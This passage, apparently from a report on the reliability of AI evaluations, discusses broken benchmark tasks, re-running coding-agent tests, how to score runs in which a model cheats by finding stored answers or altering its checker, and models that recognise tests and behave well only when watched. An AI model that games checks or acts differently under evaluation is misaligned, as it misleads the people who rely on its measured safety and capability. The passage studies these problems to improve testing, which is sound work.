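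Later in 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult set of problems, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, which covers only problems that models often failed. OpenAI chose those problems because they were more likely to be faulty. The Verified audit found faults in about 16% of the full set of 500 problems, but it didn't examine most of them.

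As in the paired tests of aircraft collision avoidance systems, comparing two agents on the same problems removes part of the error, because a faulty test can reject both agents' solutions. But when it does, that problem gives no information about which agent is better. A test that accepts only one way of solving a problem can also favour the agent that works that way.

A solution can also fail because of the computer that tests it. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-tests saved solutions from a coding agent that rewrites its own software and uses test results to choose between versions. Each solution gets three runs with four processors and three with a quarter of one processor. The agent plays no part in these runs, so it can't be responsible when a result changes. If a solution fails only when processing power is short, the overloaded computer is the likely cause. If all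 six runs agree with each other but not with the original result, the testing software has probably changed since then.

Tests can also give an agent credit for work that other software did. Ahmadi Achachlouei built an artificial set of five faults in a bank's financial model, three of which ordinary automatic checks already report. A simple script that repeated the checks' findings scored three out of five. He therefore credits an agent only for faults that the checks miss, and on those two the script scored zero. If someone later automates one of the agent's discoveries, the new check becomes part of the baseline for the next round.

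His own test software had nine defects that its checks missed and only deliberate reviews exposed. One early version passed all 41 of its checks even though its comparison program never ran the software it was supposed to compare, so every comparison passed.

### Runs in which the model cheats

Sometimes a model passes a test without doing the task, for example by finding the stored answers or altering the program that checks its work. A tester has to decide whether such a run counts as a success, a failure or neither.

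METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For this model, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so the higher figure mainly shows how much the result depends on the way cheating is scored.

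How to count cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement. A company that wants to know how much work it can give the model should count cheating as failure, because the work isn't done. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried has less reason to trust the lower figure, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. In a safety test, cheating can itself be the failure that testers are looking for. Testers who decide how to count cheating only after seeing the results can pick the figure they prefer, and here the two figures differ by a factor of more than 20.

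### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. A model that can tell the two apart may not. Let r be the share of tests that it recognises, f₁ its failure rate in those tests, and f₂ its failure rate in the others and in real use. The tester then measures

r·f₁ + (1 − r)·f₂

but wants to know f₂. If the model recognises 90% of tests, never fails in them and otherwise fails 1% of the time, the measured rate is 0.1%, ten times too low. More runs of the same kind only measure this wrong figure more precisely. A clean run of 299 tests would contain only about 30 that the model hadn't recognised, and by the zero-failure bound these are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

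Testers who use too many easy situations can correct for this by weighting the results. To correct for recognised tests in the same way, they would need to know which tests the model had recognised, and they usually can't observe that directly. Comparing versions of the model doesn't solve the problem either. If an update raises the share of recognised tests from 90% to 99%, the measured failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, although users still see failures 1% of the time. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, if a model takes a dangerous situation for an exercise and acts more recklessly than it would in reality.

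Wu and Hilton discuss the worst case, a model that looks for signs of being in training and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest defining a distribution of inputs that gives some probability, however small, to everything the model might receive in use. Testers would then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour across that distribution, without having to guess which input would trigger it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident. Their own experiments are much more limited, covering only single tokens from very small models.

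Developers can also keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using it to forecast how long the model can stay in service at low risk. Because these queries come from users, there is no artificial test for the model to detect, but the measurements begin only once people are using it.
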